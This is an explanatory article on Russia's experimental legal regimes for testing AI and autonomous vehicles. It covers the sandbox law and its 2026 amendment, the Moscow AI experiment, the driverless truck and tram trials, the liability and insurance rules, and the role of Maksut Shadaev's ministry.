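# Maksut Shadaev and experimental legal regimes for testing AI in Russia

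## What is an experimental legal regime, and which ministry runs it?

An experimental legal regime is a time-limited set of special rules under which named companies, sole traders or public bodies may test a technology that ordinary Russian law blocks or does not yet cover. Russia had launched 19 of them by June 2026, most for drones and driverless vehicles. Many lawyers call them regulatory sandboxes, but *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как механизм внедрения цифровых инноваций* (Zemlyannikova, 2025) treats the two as different instruments. The regimes are based on a general law, Federal Law 258-FZ, *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020). President Vladimir Putin signed it on 31 July 2020, and it took effect on 28 January 2021, according to *Russia Adopts Law on Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), by the law firm Debevoise. By then,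 Moscow was already running its own AI experiment under a separate law.

Maksut Shadaev has been Russia's minister of digital development, communications and mass media since 21 January 2020, a period that covers the whole history of the regimes. He came from the state-owned telecoms company Rostelecom and kept the post when the cabinet changed in May 2024. His ministry makes policy on information technology, but for the most part it does not run the regimes.

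The rules on personal data show how a regime works. A company normally needs people's consent, or another ground recognised by the personal-data law, to process their records. Since July 2021, a regime's programme (the government act that sets its rules) has also been able to let participants process records after removing the details that identify people. Participants given this permission have stricter duties. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and when they leave the regime they must stop processing the data and destroy whatever they still hold. They must do so with certified software, following a procedure set by the federal body for IT policy, which from the description appears to be Shadaev's ministry.

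Every programme must list the provisions of ordinary law that do not apply to participants and the binding provisions that apply instead. A programme can change or exclude a provision of a federal statute only if that statute expressly allows it, so Parliament has had to add such permissions to existing statutes. The 1995 road-safety law, for example, now has a clause allowing programmes to refine the law's defined terms. Programmes cannot cover some areas at all, including state secrets, the security of critical information infrastructure, and goods whose sale the law restricts or bans. Participants get no tax relief.

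### How a proposal becomes a regime

The general sandbox law covers eight fields: medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry. The Government (the federal cabinet) can add others. The technology must also be on an official list, set out in Government Resolution 1750 of October 2020. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) describes the list as ten types of technology with about 50 sub-types, from machine learning and speech recognition to quantum computing.

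The procedure below follows the law as it stood after the July 2021 amendments. The financial sector has its own version of the procedure, in which the Bank of Russia makes the decisions.

1. **Proposal.** A company, a sole trader or a state body sends a proposal and a draft programme to the "authorised body", the federal ministry that coordinates the regimes. Local authorities may do so for public services. Foreign companies may not apply, nor may Russian companies in which firms from listed offshore jurisdictions hold half or more of the capital. Bankruptcy proceedings, large tax debts and directors with criminal records also rule an applicant out. The authorised body has 15 working days to check all this.
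2. **Review.** The proposal then goes to the "regulating body", which is the ministry that makes policy in the field concerned, and to a business association chosen by the Government. If the regime would cover a single region, that region's government reviews it too. Each has 25 working days to answer yes, yes with changes, or no. The authorised body then takes up to 15 more for an opinion of its own.
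3. **Sorting.** If the authorised body, the regulating body and the region all say no, the proposal is dead. If all three want changes, it goes back to the applicant, who may revise and resubmit it. If all three say yes, it goes to the Government. Conflicting answers go to a coordinating body, whose job is to settle disputes between agencies.
4. **Adoption.** The Government establishes the regime and approves its programme by decree. It has 30 working days to consider the proposal.

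These deadlines add up to 85 working days, or about four months, for a proposal that everyone supports. The third step matters most when someone objects. A ministry's objection sends the proposal to the coordinating body rather than ending it, but that body must refuse the regime if it fails to settle the disagreement. A ministry that keeps objecting therefore has something close to a veto, unless the others can persuade it. The business association has no such power, because its written opinion does not count in the sorting.

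On 19 June 2026 the Government issued a decree setting up an experimental legal regime for driverless mining machines at two deposits, Ozernoye in Buryatia and Peschanka in Chukotka, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Законы, вступающие в силу с 27 июня* (2026). The regime applies only at these two sites, will last three years, and covers open-pit work with machines that use AI and computer vision.

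Other firms can join a regime that is already running if its programme allows that. They apply to the regulating body, not the authorised one. The regulating body has 30 working days to prepare an opinion, with the authorised body's agreement, and the Government then amends its decree to add the firm. A programme can instead allow the regulating body to admit firms by its own decision, without an amendment.

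A participant must tell its customers that the regime exists and how its rules differ from ordinary law. Customers who go ahead after that have legally consented to the special rules. People who have no dealings with the participant, such as passers-by, get notices at the entrances to the territory. Since 2024, a programme must also include terms on liability insurance, as the explanatory leaflet *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима* sets out.

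### How a regime ends

Each regime is meant to end with a decision on whether its special rules should become general law. Participants report their results at least 70 working days before the regime ends, or 25 if it lasts a year or less. The authorised body then has 30 working days to combine these reports into one analytical report, assessing the results against the indicators in the programme, and must hold a public discussion. The authorised body, the regulating body and the business association then each take a position on whether the special rules should become general law as they stand, with changes, or not at all. At this stage, disagreement from the business association alone is enough to send the question to the coordinating body.

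If the answer is favourable, the authorised body proposes changes to general regulation. The Government can decide that the law should change, in which case the regime continues until the new rules take effect, for at most one more year. Or it can extend the regime by a year for participants who carried out the programme and agree to stay. The second option lets the Government postpone deciding whether the law should change, so figures on extensions may include regimes still awaiting that decision.

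The Government may also close a regime early if it has had no participants for six months in a row, or if its tests have exposed unforeseen dangers to life, property or rights that the participant cannot remove in time. A participant loses its status after more than two breaches of the programme in a year, or more than one gross breach, and can challenge that decision in court.

### Whose regimes are they?

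The general sandbox law leaves the choice of authorised body to the Government, and official correspondence shows that the Ministry of Economic Development fills that role. When Sber Automotive Technologies, a driverless-vehicle developer, and a group of co-applicants proposed a regime for carrying passengers and freight in several regions, their proposal went to the ministry, which sent it out for review, citing the articles on the authorised body's duties. The Irkutsk regional government's *Об отдельных вопросах, связанных с рассмотрением инициативных предложений* (2021) likewise gave the handling of proposals to the region's own economic development ministry.

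The Ministry of Economic Development comes closest to running the regimes. As the authorised body, it screens applicants, gives its own opinion on each regime, keeps the public register, expels participants and writes the final report.

The regulating body depends on the field. By the law's definition, it should be the Ministry of Transport for driverless cars and the Ministry of Health for medical AI. In finance, the Bank of Russia is both the authorised and the regulating body and also adopts the programme, powers that in other fields are divided between two ministries and the cabinet.

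Shadaev's ministry has no obvious regime of its own to regulate, because none of the eight named fields is information technology or communications. Public services come closest, since so many of them are online. The ministry does have a say whenever a proposal touches its powers, because the regulating body must clear its opinion with the other federal agencies concerned. It also sets the procedure for destroying anonymised data, and Shadaev, like every minister, sits in the cabinet that adopts the decrees. These are real powers, but they only make the ministry a participant in the process. Crediting or blaming Shadaev for a particular regime therefore requires evidence about that regime beyond his title.

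### The 2026 amendment

The biggest change to the system since 2020 also began outside his ministry. Three senators, Andrei Yatskin, Andrei Klishas and Artem Sheikin, drafted bill 1158700-8, according to the Federation Council notice *Одобрен закон, совершенствующий механизмы применения экспериментальных правовых режимов и расширение их возможностей*. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in its final readings by 10 June 2026, the date of Prime's *Госдума упростила внедрение экспериментальных режимов в цифровой сфере* (2026). The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 June. RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон о внедрении экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026) reported on 26 June that Putin had signed it and that the text was on the official publication site. The law took effect on the day it was published.

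The bill's main target was a condition that officials call the "legal barrier". Until then, the Government could set up a regime only if existing rules made an innovation impossible or seriously difficult. This condition made sense if a regime was seen as an exemption from existing rules, but it worked badly for technologies that had no rules at all. According to the bill's explanatory note, which the legal news agency RAPSI summarised in *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026), AI had no legislation of its own, so firms could test it only inside fields that were already regulated. Driverless cars qualified because existing traffic rules restricted them. Two other proposals, for driverless ground vehicles at airports and for the exchange of industrial data, never got started.

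The condition has now been removed. Special rules used to be rules that differed from general regulation, but they can now also cover matters that general regulation does not address. A programme can therefore set the first legal rules for a technology, though only for its participants. The senators rewrote the aims of the regimes to match. The 2020 text included the aim of improving general regulation on the basis of results, and the amendment adds the aim of developing it.

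Programmes may impose duties that are absent from ordinary law or worded differently there. RAPSI also lists this as a novelty, but it seems only partly new, because the earlier text already required the drafters of programmes to list such duties. The rule on anonymised data is an example. Programmes can now impose these duties without an obstructive legal rule to justify them.

The amendment also raised the maximum term from three years to five. According to RAPSI, the sponsors noted that the Government had extended six of seven programmes nearing their end and that two further extensions were in preparation. They concluded that three years is usually too short to test an innovation and assess the results. Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's economic policy committee, said a longer term would also avoid the paperwork of repeated extensions, RIA Novosti reported. Both points may be right,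 but the six extensions could also have happened because the tests went well and the ministries were slow to write the permanent rules. In that case, two more years would reduce the pressure on the ministries, which caused the delay.

A smaller change lets a participant give up its status at its own request. Sheikin presented this on the Federation Council's site as a convenience for companies.

The argument that AI had no law of its own was out of date within a month, when Putin signed a framework law on AI. Goncharuk (2026), in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, describes the law as setting general directions and basic terms. It creates categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models and divides powers over AI among the president, the Government, federal agencies, state corporations and the Bank of Russia. A law this general does not set rules for running a driverless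 baggage tractor at an airport, so the practical case for dropping the barrier probably still holds.

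## What have the Moscow AI experiment and the driverless-vehicle regimes tested?

Russia's first legal experiment with AI began in Moscow on 1 July 2020, a month before Putin signed the general sandbox law. Federal Law 123-FZ, the Moscow AI law, established it for five years. The law dates from 24 April 2020. St Petersburg University gives the date as 24 May, but that must be a mistake, because by 11 May Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) was already describing the law as adopted.

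The experiment originated in the State Duma, not in Shadaev's ministry. First Deputy Speaker Alexander Zhukov and fellow member Irina Belykh wrote the bill, which let the Moscow city government set the conditions, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). Companies and sole traders registered in the city could apply to join.

The law defines AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning and making decisions without a predefined algorithm, and that produces results at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. Read literally, this definition excludes any system that performs worse than a person, which is an odd limit for an experiment with immature technology.

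The law's most concrete change was to amend two articles of the federal personal-data law: Article 6, which lists the grounds for processing personal data, and Article 10, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records. The amendments allowed anonymised records, including health records, to be processed for the experiment. Moscow had this permission a year before the regimes under the general sandbox law got theirs. Belikova, in *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*, argues that such changes follow from the shift to a data-based economy. She also finds that people's fears and prejudices about AI cancel out much of its benefit, and suggests dealing with them separately.

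The Moscow experiment was meant to examine how AI technologies work and which sectors need them, and then to decide whether to change the law, according to the law firm Lidings in *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*. CEE Legal Matters also expected amendments to existing rules in *Experimental AI Regime to Be Introduced in Moscow*. The experiment's term ended on 1 July 2025, but neither the city nor the federal Government appears to have published an evaluation. It is also unclear how many firms joined, what they tested, and whether any of their permissions remained valid after that date. Belikova cites a 2023 monograph on the first stage of a Moscow experiment with computer vision in radiology, but judging by its title, it covers diagnostic software and not how the special rules worked.

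The Moscow experiment may have produced advice on an AI law, but Parliament had not passed one by mid-June 2026, almost a year after the experiment's term ended.

### Nineteen regimes, mostly for vehicles

More has been published about the regimes under the general sandbox law. Of the 19 that Russia had launched by June 2026, 11 concern drones, four ground vehicles, two medicine and two public services, RAPSI reported. They had more than 225 participants, including 201 companies and other legal entities, 23 sole traders and two public authorities. More than 150,000 people had received services through them. The 19 do not include the regime for driverless mining machines, which came two days after RAPSI published this count.

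Fifteen of the 19 regimes are about things that fly or drive. It would be misleading to call the regimes an AI policy, because they look more like a policy for autonomous transport with a few experiments in medicine and public services. A drone needs permission to enter airspace whether software or a person flying it remotely is in control, so a drone regime may involve a lot of AI or almost none. None of the four categories covers chatbots, hiring software or AI agents. The old "legal barrier" condition probably explains much of this, since few existing rules restrict chatbots.

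### Trucks

RAPSI counts four ground-vehicle regimes but does not name them. Officials and companies usually publish results by vehicle type without saying which decree applied, so it is hard to match results to regimes. One of the regimes, under Government Resolution 2495, covers taxi and truck transport services. Trucks have produced by far the most data.

Three developers are running the truck tests: the truck maker KamAZ, the technology company Yandex, and Navio, the new name of Sber Automotive Technologies. Sergeyeva, in *Минтранс планирует запустить беспилотные грузовики без водителей к 2028 году*, describes tests on four highways: the M-11 from Moscow to St Petersburg, the M-12 towards Kazan, the M-4 Don to the south, and the TsKAD ring road around Moscow. Eleven trucks were on the M-4 in June 2026. Kunitsyna reported in *Минтранс сообщил о запуске тестовых беспилотных грузовиков на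 трассе М-4 "Дон"* that Andrei Nikitin, then transport minister, said his ministry chose this road for its complexity, because toll and free sections alternate.

The distances come from a public counter built on ERA-GLONASS, Russia's satellite-based emergency system for vehicles. In August 2026 the Ministry of Transport put the total since 2023 at more than 20 million km, with 121 trucks in service, according to the Moskva news agency's *Больше 20 млн км проехали беспилотные грузовики в России с 2023 года*. By 19 November there were 129 trucks and the total had passed 22.5 million km, all without accidents, according to Prime's *Беспилотные грузовики проехали более 22,5 миллионов километров без аварий* (2026). The increase is about 20,000 km per truck in roughly three months, a commercial workload that fits Nikitin's statement that the trucks carry freight every day.

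The accident record is good, but it is weaker evidence about driverless trucks than it seems, because people did a fair amount of the driving. In November the ministry and the company GLONASS, which operates the platform, began measuring what share of their distance the trucks drive without human intervention. The average for nine trucks from 1 to 20 November was 66%, and the share reached 98% on some routes, according to RBC's *Доля автономного пробега робофур достигла 98% на отдельных маршрутах* (2026). If 66% held for the whole fleet since 2023, the software would have driven about 15 million of the 22.5 million km. The real figure is probably lower, since the software was presumably worse in 2023. Nine trucks over 20 days are also a small sample, and the published average does not show why people took over.

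A person also sat in the cab to prevent accidents. The state news site Vesti noted in late November that someone still supervises from there, so hauliers save nothing on drivers' pay. The accident-free record therefore reflects both the software and the human supervisor, and the published figures don't show whether the software would have done as well alone.

Even if the lack of accidents were due entirely to the software, 22.5 million km would be enough to judge only some kinds of accident. When a test records no accidents, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate (at 95% confidence) at about three divided by the distance driven, which here is one accident per 7.5 million km. That is informative about ordinary collisions, but human drivers have fatal crashes less often than that, so the tests provide very little evidence about fatal crashes. The announcements also don't define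 "accident".

On 17 November 2025 the Government extended the truck regime to 2028, added new regions and permitted trips with nobody in the cab, the news site Infox reported. A year later the companies still had drivers in the cabs, and the ministry's target for driverless trucks on public roads was 2028, so the law was evidently not the only obstacle.

### Trams, taxis and buses

Moscow's driverless tram has travelled a much shorter distance but has made more progress in carrying passengers. The Moscow Metro runs the tram and writes its software in-house at a development centre in Kuntsevo, in the west of the city. City trials began in May 2024 without passengers, with a driver on board and a system duplicating the driver's actions. In August 2024 the head of the city's transport department, Maxim Liksutov, promised test rides with passengers from September and a full launch before the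 end of 2025, according to www1.ru's *Not a single accident* (2024). Regular passenger trips began in September 2025, so the city roughly kept to its timetable.

In an October 2025 presentation, the Metro reported more than 15,000 km covered and no traffic violations during the checks, and credited the regime with making the project possible. One truck covers more than that distance in three months, so the clean record is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. A tram is an easier case, though, because it cannot leave its rails and the software mainly has to decide when to brake.

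St Petersburg is testing driverless trams, and the tram regime now also covers the Nizhny Novgorod and Sverdlovsk regions. The Sverdlovsk test site is the tram line in Verkhnyaya Pyshma. Trials in the Tatarstan cities of Naberezhnye Chelny and Nizhnekamsk are due in 2027. Polina Davydova, director of the industry association Digital Transport and Logistics, gave this list to the Moskva agency in early December 2026. Moscow also plans to extend its driverless tram network by the end of 2026, Vesti reported, and the Metro is testing a driverless train.

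Taxis are far behind, although Resolution 2495 covers them. In 2025 the Ministry of Transport did not expect driverless taxis on city routes until after 2030, according to Infox. In March 2026 Nikitin said the first trial trips with passengers could start three or four years after the freight tests finish. He presumably meant road vehicles, since trams were already carrying passengers by then.

No regime covers buses yet. On 10 August 2026 Nikitin proposed adding them, at a meeting of the State Council (a body that advises the president) on public transport. According to the Moskva agency, the proposed pilot areas were Moscow and the surrounding region, St Petersburg, Tatarstan and the Far East. The Ministry of Economic Development then drafted a change to Resolution 2495 that would admit minibuses of up to 5 tonnes and larger city and intercity buses. The change would also let them carry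 turquoise lights that come on whenever the vehicle is driving itself. In early December Davydova still described approval of this change as the condition for a mass launch.

Nikitin has also said that driverless buses need a legal basis and proof that the system is 100% reliable in any road conditions, in remarks carried by the radio station Govorit Moskva. The minister gave no launch date. No test can provide that proof, because testing can show that failures are rare but not that there will be none. Someone will have to choose an acceptable failure rate, and the Government does not appear to have published one.

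### The bill on highly automated vehicles

On 13 November 2026 the Government sent the State Duma a bill that would take driverless vehicles out of the regimes and give them permanent rules. The Ministry of Transport had been working on it since 2021, according to the business daily Kommersant, and published a draft for comment in January 2026. The bill covers vehicles at three levels of automation:

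- **Level 3:** the vehicle drives itself, but a driver must take over when it signals.
- **Level 4:** the vehicle needs no driver under specified conditions.
- **Level 5:** the vehicle can handle any road situation.

To go on the road, a vehicle would need registration in Russia (optional for trams), compulsory third-party insurance, a "black box" that continuously records its operation, a connection to ERA-GLONASS and protection against outside interference. Vehicles that met these conditions could carry freight and passengers, including as taxis and on scheduled routes.

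According to RAPSI's account of the bill, vehicles at levels 4 and 5 could drive themselves only while connected to a remote support service. This would apply even to vehicles able to drive anywhere. The service's operators would monitor the vehicles and could take control. They would have to complete training approved by the Ministry of Transport, report accidents to the traffic police and call the emergency services if anyone was hurt. They would also have to stop or restrict vehicles when the Interior Ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) or certain other agencies demanded it.

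Other provisions favour Russian firms. Only authorised workshops could service the vehicles, except for tyre work and refuelling, and majority foreign-owned workshops could not qualify. In regions without an authorised workshop, the manufacturer or its representative could do the work. Data on the vehicles' operation would have to stay in Russia. A foreign manufacturer would need a representative in the country who provides a bank guarantee and shares liability for defects with the manufacturer and the developer of the driving system.

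The bill holds liable whoever controlled the vehicle's movement at the time of an accident, taking into account the vehicle's level of automation. RAPSI points out that the bill does not specify who that is when the vehicle is driving itself. In practice it may often be the owner, who pays if there was no driver or nobody can identify the driver, according to Kommersant's report on the bill. Russian civil law already treats a car as a "source of increased danger", whose owner can be liable without being at fault, and the bill keeps that principle for cases where the person in control does not have to pay. Black-box records would count as evidence of liability.

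The insurance rules would also let an insurer recover a payout from an owner who failed to install a mandatory software update, if this caused the accident or increased the damage. Insurers would get access to the vehicle's crash data. The usual price adjustments for claims history and for the driver's age and experience would not apply. Vladimir Gruzdev, who chairs the Association of Lawyers of Russia, told Prime that owners would instead pay a higher price set by a Bank of Russia multiplier, at least until the bank approves special tariffs.

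The bill had just reached the Duma by early December, and there were no reports of a vote. On 27 November the business daily Vedomosti reported that companies were asking deputies to speed it up. Davydova's association hopes it will pass by the end of the year. The rules would take effect on 1 September 2027 and overlap with the extended truck regime for some months.

The law would still need more than 30 by-laws, according to Davydova. The Ministry of Transport has until 1 September 2027, the day the main law would start, to prepare the penalties as separate amendments to the administrative and criminal codes. Unless the ministry finishes early, the duties will apply before there are specific penalties for breaking them.

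### Which of these rules came from the tests?

Several of the bill's technical requirements match what developers have already tried. The trucks already report to ERA-GLONASS, and the bill would make the connection compulsory. The Moskva agency reported in August that developers had also been using the platform to test protection against cyberattacks and a central mechanism for forcibly stopping vehicles in an emergency. The bill would require protection from interference and oblige remote operators to stop vehicles when the security agencies demand it.

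The order of events makes it hard to say that the tests produced these rules. The ministry began drafting in 2021, two years before the truck counter starts, and the January 2026 draft came out seven months before the agency's report on the cyberattack and emergency-stop tests. Developers may have been testing equipment that officials had already decided to require. Such tests would still be useful for showing whether a requirement is workable, but officials would not have learned from them what to require. The share of autonomous driving is perhaps the most relevant measure for deciding when a cab can be empty, but it cannot have shaped the bill much, because the ministry was still collecting the first figures when the Government submitted the bill.

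The connection is weakest for liability and insurance. If the trucks really had no accidents, the tests gave the drafters no disputed black-box recordings to learn from, and no claims in which owner, operator and developer blamed one another. The results do not explain the higher insurance price either, since an accident-free fleet would normally support a discount. The drafters may have judged, reasonably, that a record achieved with a person in every cab was not enough to estimate the risk with no one in the cab.

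## Who pays when AI causes harm inside a regime?

Customers of a company taking part in an experimental regime accept the special rules by choosing to deal with it. A pedestrian hit by the company's driverless truck has usually not agreed to those rules, and has at most walked past a notice. The general sandbox law lets Parliament add guarantees, such as a right to refuse, for people who enter into legal relations with a participant, but these do not help people who have had no dealings with the company.

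The pedestrian would also struggle to prove what went wrong. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) lists KamAZ, the haulier Globaltruck Logistic, the retail groups Magnit and X5, and the state road company Avtodor among the participants in the regime for driverless trucks on the M-11 motorway. If one of these trucks brakes too late, the cause could be a sensor, a software update, poor maintenance or the person supervising, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

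A regime can also remove checks that normally take place before any harm occurs. Buryaga and colleagues note that the usual requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council do not apply to AI-assisted health care inside a regime. Applicants must still assess the risks to life, health and property and propose ways to reduce them, but compensation matters more when there are fewer checks beforehand.

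### What the 2024 amendments added

Federal Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024, in force since 5 January 2025, is the main attempt to deal with this problem. It goes back to December 2021, when Putin instructed the Government to work on identifying who is responsible for harm caused by AI and on a common approach to insurance. He returned to the subject twice after that, according to Neznamov and colleagues, who all work for Sberbank, a large AI developer. The State Duma passed the bill on 19 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*.

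Before the amendments, a programme could require participants to insure their liability. Now every programme must include terms on insurance. Participating companies and sole traders must insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, whether or not AI caused it. The explanatory leaflet does not mention public bodies, so they appear to be exempt.

Harm to privacy also seems to fall outside the required cover. This gap is significant because regimes can let participants process anonymised personal data without consent. If someone identifies a patient from anonymised health records, the patient may suffer badly without any injury or damage to property.

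Each programme sets the insured sum and defines the events that trigger a payment, according to *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* (Battakhov and Ovchinnikova, 2024). The law does not specify how much cover a participant needs, so the amount an injured person can expect from an insurer may differ between programmes.

Participants must also keep a register of the intellectual property they create in the regime, including anything made with AI. *AI News Digest* (2024), by the law firm Zuykov, lists access to information about those responsible for harm among the amendments' aims. A register may help show who created a piece of software, but finding out what a truck's sensors detected just before a crash requires a driving log, which the 2026 vehicle bill would make compulsory.

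The amendments also made the regimes easier to use. The bill dropped the requirement that applicants have no criminal record, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Government can now extend a regime by up to three years while changing its conditions, which is probably how the truck regime got its extension to 2028.

### The investigating commission

When AI causes harm inside a regime, the regulating body must set up a commission to establish the circumstances. For a driverless truck, that body should be the Ministry of Transport. The Ministry of Economic Development set out the procedure in its Order 752 of 26 November 2024. Shadaev's ministry would have to run an inquiry only if it were the regulating body.

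The commission includes representatives of the regulating body and may include other interested parties, such as business associations and outside experts. It gives an opinion on the nature and extent of the harm and how it happened, including technical failures and mistakes in developing or deploying the AI. It must also say whether measures are needed to prevent similar harm. Zuykov mentions no deadline for this work, and neither does Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025), a legal publisher's summary of the order.

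The Ministry of Economic Development can use the commission's conclusion as grounds for suspending a participant's status. Suspension is a serious threat to a company whose trucks depend on the special rules, but it doesn't compensate anyone who was injured. Neither summary describes the conclusion as binding on an insurer or a court, though a court would presumably weigh it with the other evidence. The conclusion could still be very useful to an injured person, who would otherwise have to pay for a technical investigation and persuade the companies to hand over their data.

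Its usefulness will depend on the commission's independence, which there are reasons to doubt. The Ministry of Transport chooses test roads, publishes the trucks' safety record and drafted the bill to legalise them, so a finding that the technology is dangerous would embarrass the ministry. Business representatives may also sit on the commission. Neither summary mentions a seat for the injured person, although "interested parties" may include them.

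### Did the amendments change who is liable?

It is hard to find a provision in the amendments that widens responsibility for harm, although Zuykov and Digital Policy Alert describe them as doing so. Zuykov stresses the rule that participants owe compensation even for harm caused by lawful actions, but the general sandbox law already contained that rule by 2021, along with the principle that whoever caused the harm pays for it under civil law. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also think the Civil Code's general rules apply.

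The amendments therefore seem to help establish the facts and secure payment without changing the rules on liability. Putin had asked for a way to identify those responsible, and the amendments created a procedure for investigating each case.

Under Article 1064 of the Civil Code, anyone who causes harm must normally compensate for it in full unless they prove that they were not at fault. Harm from lawful actions gives a right to compensation only where a statute provides for it, and the general sandbox law does. A participant therefore cannot defeat a claim just by pointing out that the programme allowed the truck to drive itself. It is less clear whether the participant can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault, because the sandbox law refers back to civil law.

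For vehicles, Article 1079, the rule on sources of increased danger, largely settles who pays. Whoever lawfully holds the vehicle, usually the owner or a lessee, is liable even without fault. The main defences are force majeure and the injured person's intent. The injured person's gross negligence can reduce the sum. An injured pedestrian therefore needs to show that the vehicle caused the injury, but not why the software failed.

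When two moving vehicles collide, however, the holders' claims against each other for their own losses fall under Article 1064, so fault matters again. Fault may also matter for medical AI, since diagnostic software is not an obvious source of increased danger. An injured patient might have to argue about fault or a defective service, and would need the commission's technical findings much more than the pedestrian does.

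### An invented claim

This example and its figures are invented. A haulage company in a regime owns a driverless truck that runs on another company's software. The regime's programme requires insurance that covers up to 4 million roubles per accident for injury and 1 million for property. To keep the arithmetic simple, this policy also replaces the truck's ordinary compulsory motor insurance.

On a wet evening, the truck brakes too late, hits a pedestrian and then slides into a moving car. The haulier reports the accident to the traffic police, its insurer and the Ministry of Transport, which sets up a commission. The commission finds that the haulier's staff had left a sensor dirty and that the software had failed to slow the truck when its view got worse. The Ministry of Economic Development suspends the haulier from the regime.

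The pedestrian and the car's owner get no money from the suspension, so they turn to the insurer. Where liability insurance is compulsory, Article 931 of the Civil Code lets injured people claim directly from the insurer, up to the insured sum. The insurer pays 4 million of the 5 million roubles the pedestrian needs for treatment and lost earnings, and 1 million of the 1.5 million needed to repair the car. The policy excludes compensation for suffering, as ordinary compulsory motor insurance in Russia does.

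They then sue the haulier for the rest, because Article 1072 requires an insured party to pay for any damage its insurance does not cover. The pedestrian claims the remaining 1 million and another 1 million for suffering, and does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The car's owner claims 500,000. Since this part of the accident involved two moving vehicles, the haulier tries to show that it was not at fault, but fails because of the finding about the dirty sensor. The court awards both claims in full.

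| Loss (million roubles) | Total | Insurer pays | Haulier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's treatment and lost earnings | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian's suffering | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Car repairs | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All losses | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The haulier can try to recover part of its 2.5 million from the developer. If the haulier goes bankrupt first, the pedestrian and the car's owner may never receive that money, because the insurance guarantees payment only up to its limit.

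Now suppose the sensor was clean and only the software failed. Nothing changes for the pedestrian, since the haulier is liable without fault. The car's owner could be much worse off, because if the haulier proves it was not at fault, it owes nothing for the car. Its insurer owes nothing either, since a liability policy covers only what the insured party owes. The car's owner would have to return the 1 million or never receive it, and then pursue the developer for the full 1.5 million. If the developer is a participant in the regime, it must have its own insurance. If it only supplies the haulier, it is unclear whether it must be insured, because the insurance duty applies to a category that the general sandbox law defines broadly enough to include anyone who enters into legal relations with a participant under the regime.

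The legal commentary by Garant, Zuykov and the academic lawyers includes no real case to compare with this one, and describes no commission that has met or insurer that has paid. But they were writing in 2024 and 2025, when the rules were new or not yet in force, so the lack of examples is weak evidence of what has happened since. The truck tests have officially had no accidents, so a commission would have had nothing to investigate there.

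### What lawyers want changed

Battakhov and Ovchinnikova object mainly that the law does not make clear who is liable. Different specialists build an AI system in several stages, and any of them might have made the mistake that caused the harm. A participant can take out insurance covering someone else, such as the developer, but the policy will compensate no one if that person turns out not to be liable.

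This objection is weaker for vehicles, at least when the injured person is a pedestrian, because Article 1079 already assigns liability to the vehicle's holder. It is stronger for medical software and for disputes between companies. Russian legislators have considered going further. Buryaga and colleagues describe a draft AI law, under discussion in 2025, that would have defined liability for developing and operating AI systems and required operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance.

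Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also want the statute itself to set the insured events, the sums and the procedure for payment, partly because participants must buy the insurance and so need to know exactly what the law requires. Article 936 of the Civil Code gives them some support, since it provides for a statute to set the minimum sums for compulsory insurance. This also matters to injured people, because if a court decided that the insurance was not compulsory under the Code, they might lose the right to claim directly from the insurer, unless the policy gave them that right.

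Parliament could set a minimum level of cover and let programmes require more where the risk is higher. A tram on rails and a heavy truck on a motorway do not need the same cover. Buryaga and colleagues argue more broadly that AI regulation should develop gradually, because legislators cannot write good rules for technology that people do not yet fully understand. These points justify different sums for different regimes, but not the lack of a minimum.

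Battakhov and Ovchinnikova would also extend the rules to environmental damage. A driverless mining truck could spill fuel into a river without injuring anyone or damaging anyone's property. Environmental law may already make the company pay for the clean-up, but the amendments do not require it to insure against that cost.

Alexey Efremov (2024), in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций*, argues that the special procedure for investigating harm should cover other new technologies as well as AI. This matters in practice because most of the regimes are for drones. If a remotely piloted drone loses its radio link and falls on someone, the operator's insurance should apply, but the ministry does not have to set up a commission. Limiting the procedure to AI also means the ministry has to decide whether AI caused the harm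 before it knows whether a commission is required, and in a disputed case that may be what the commission would need to find out. This problem remains even if AI failures deserve a special inquiry because they are harder to reconstruct.

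## What is the case for testing before legislating, and has Russia kept to it?

Russian officials defend testing before legislating by arguing that rules written too early slow a technology down and soon go out of date. Ministries are supposed to use the delay to learn from experimental legal regimes what to put in the law. But for most kinds of AI, Russia delayed legislating without testing anything.

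### What Shadaev has said

Shadaev does not appear to have argued for testing before legislating in any prominent speech or interview about the regimes. He has probably mentioned them at some point in almost seven years as minister, but other officials have made the public case for them. His own remarks on related subjects are mostly about new legislation.

In October, probably of 2023, he told reporters in Perm that his ministry was responsible for a bill to bring companies' big data into circulation. Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry expects big data bill to be passed this year* reports that the bill would make businesses supply data for AI development free of charge. The regimes, by contrast, let volunteers use anonymised data and impose nothing on other companies.

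In May 2024 he said Russia already had a lot of digital regulation, "but it is very fragmented", and that officials were constantly amending separate laws. He wanted one Digital Code for communications, information technology and data protection. The ministry planned to show a first version in mid-2025 and send it to the State Duma by the end of that year, according to Interfax's *Russian ministry expects to unveil draft Digital Code in mid-2025* (2024). He wasn't talking about the experimental regimes, though his complaint could apply to them, since each one adds another set of rules for a handful of firms. A code could also leave room for experiments, so his remarks are weak grounds for calling him a critic of the regimes.

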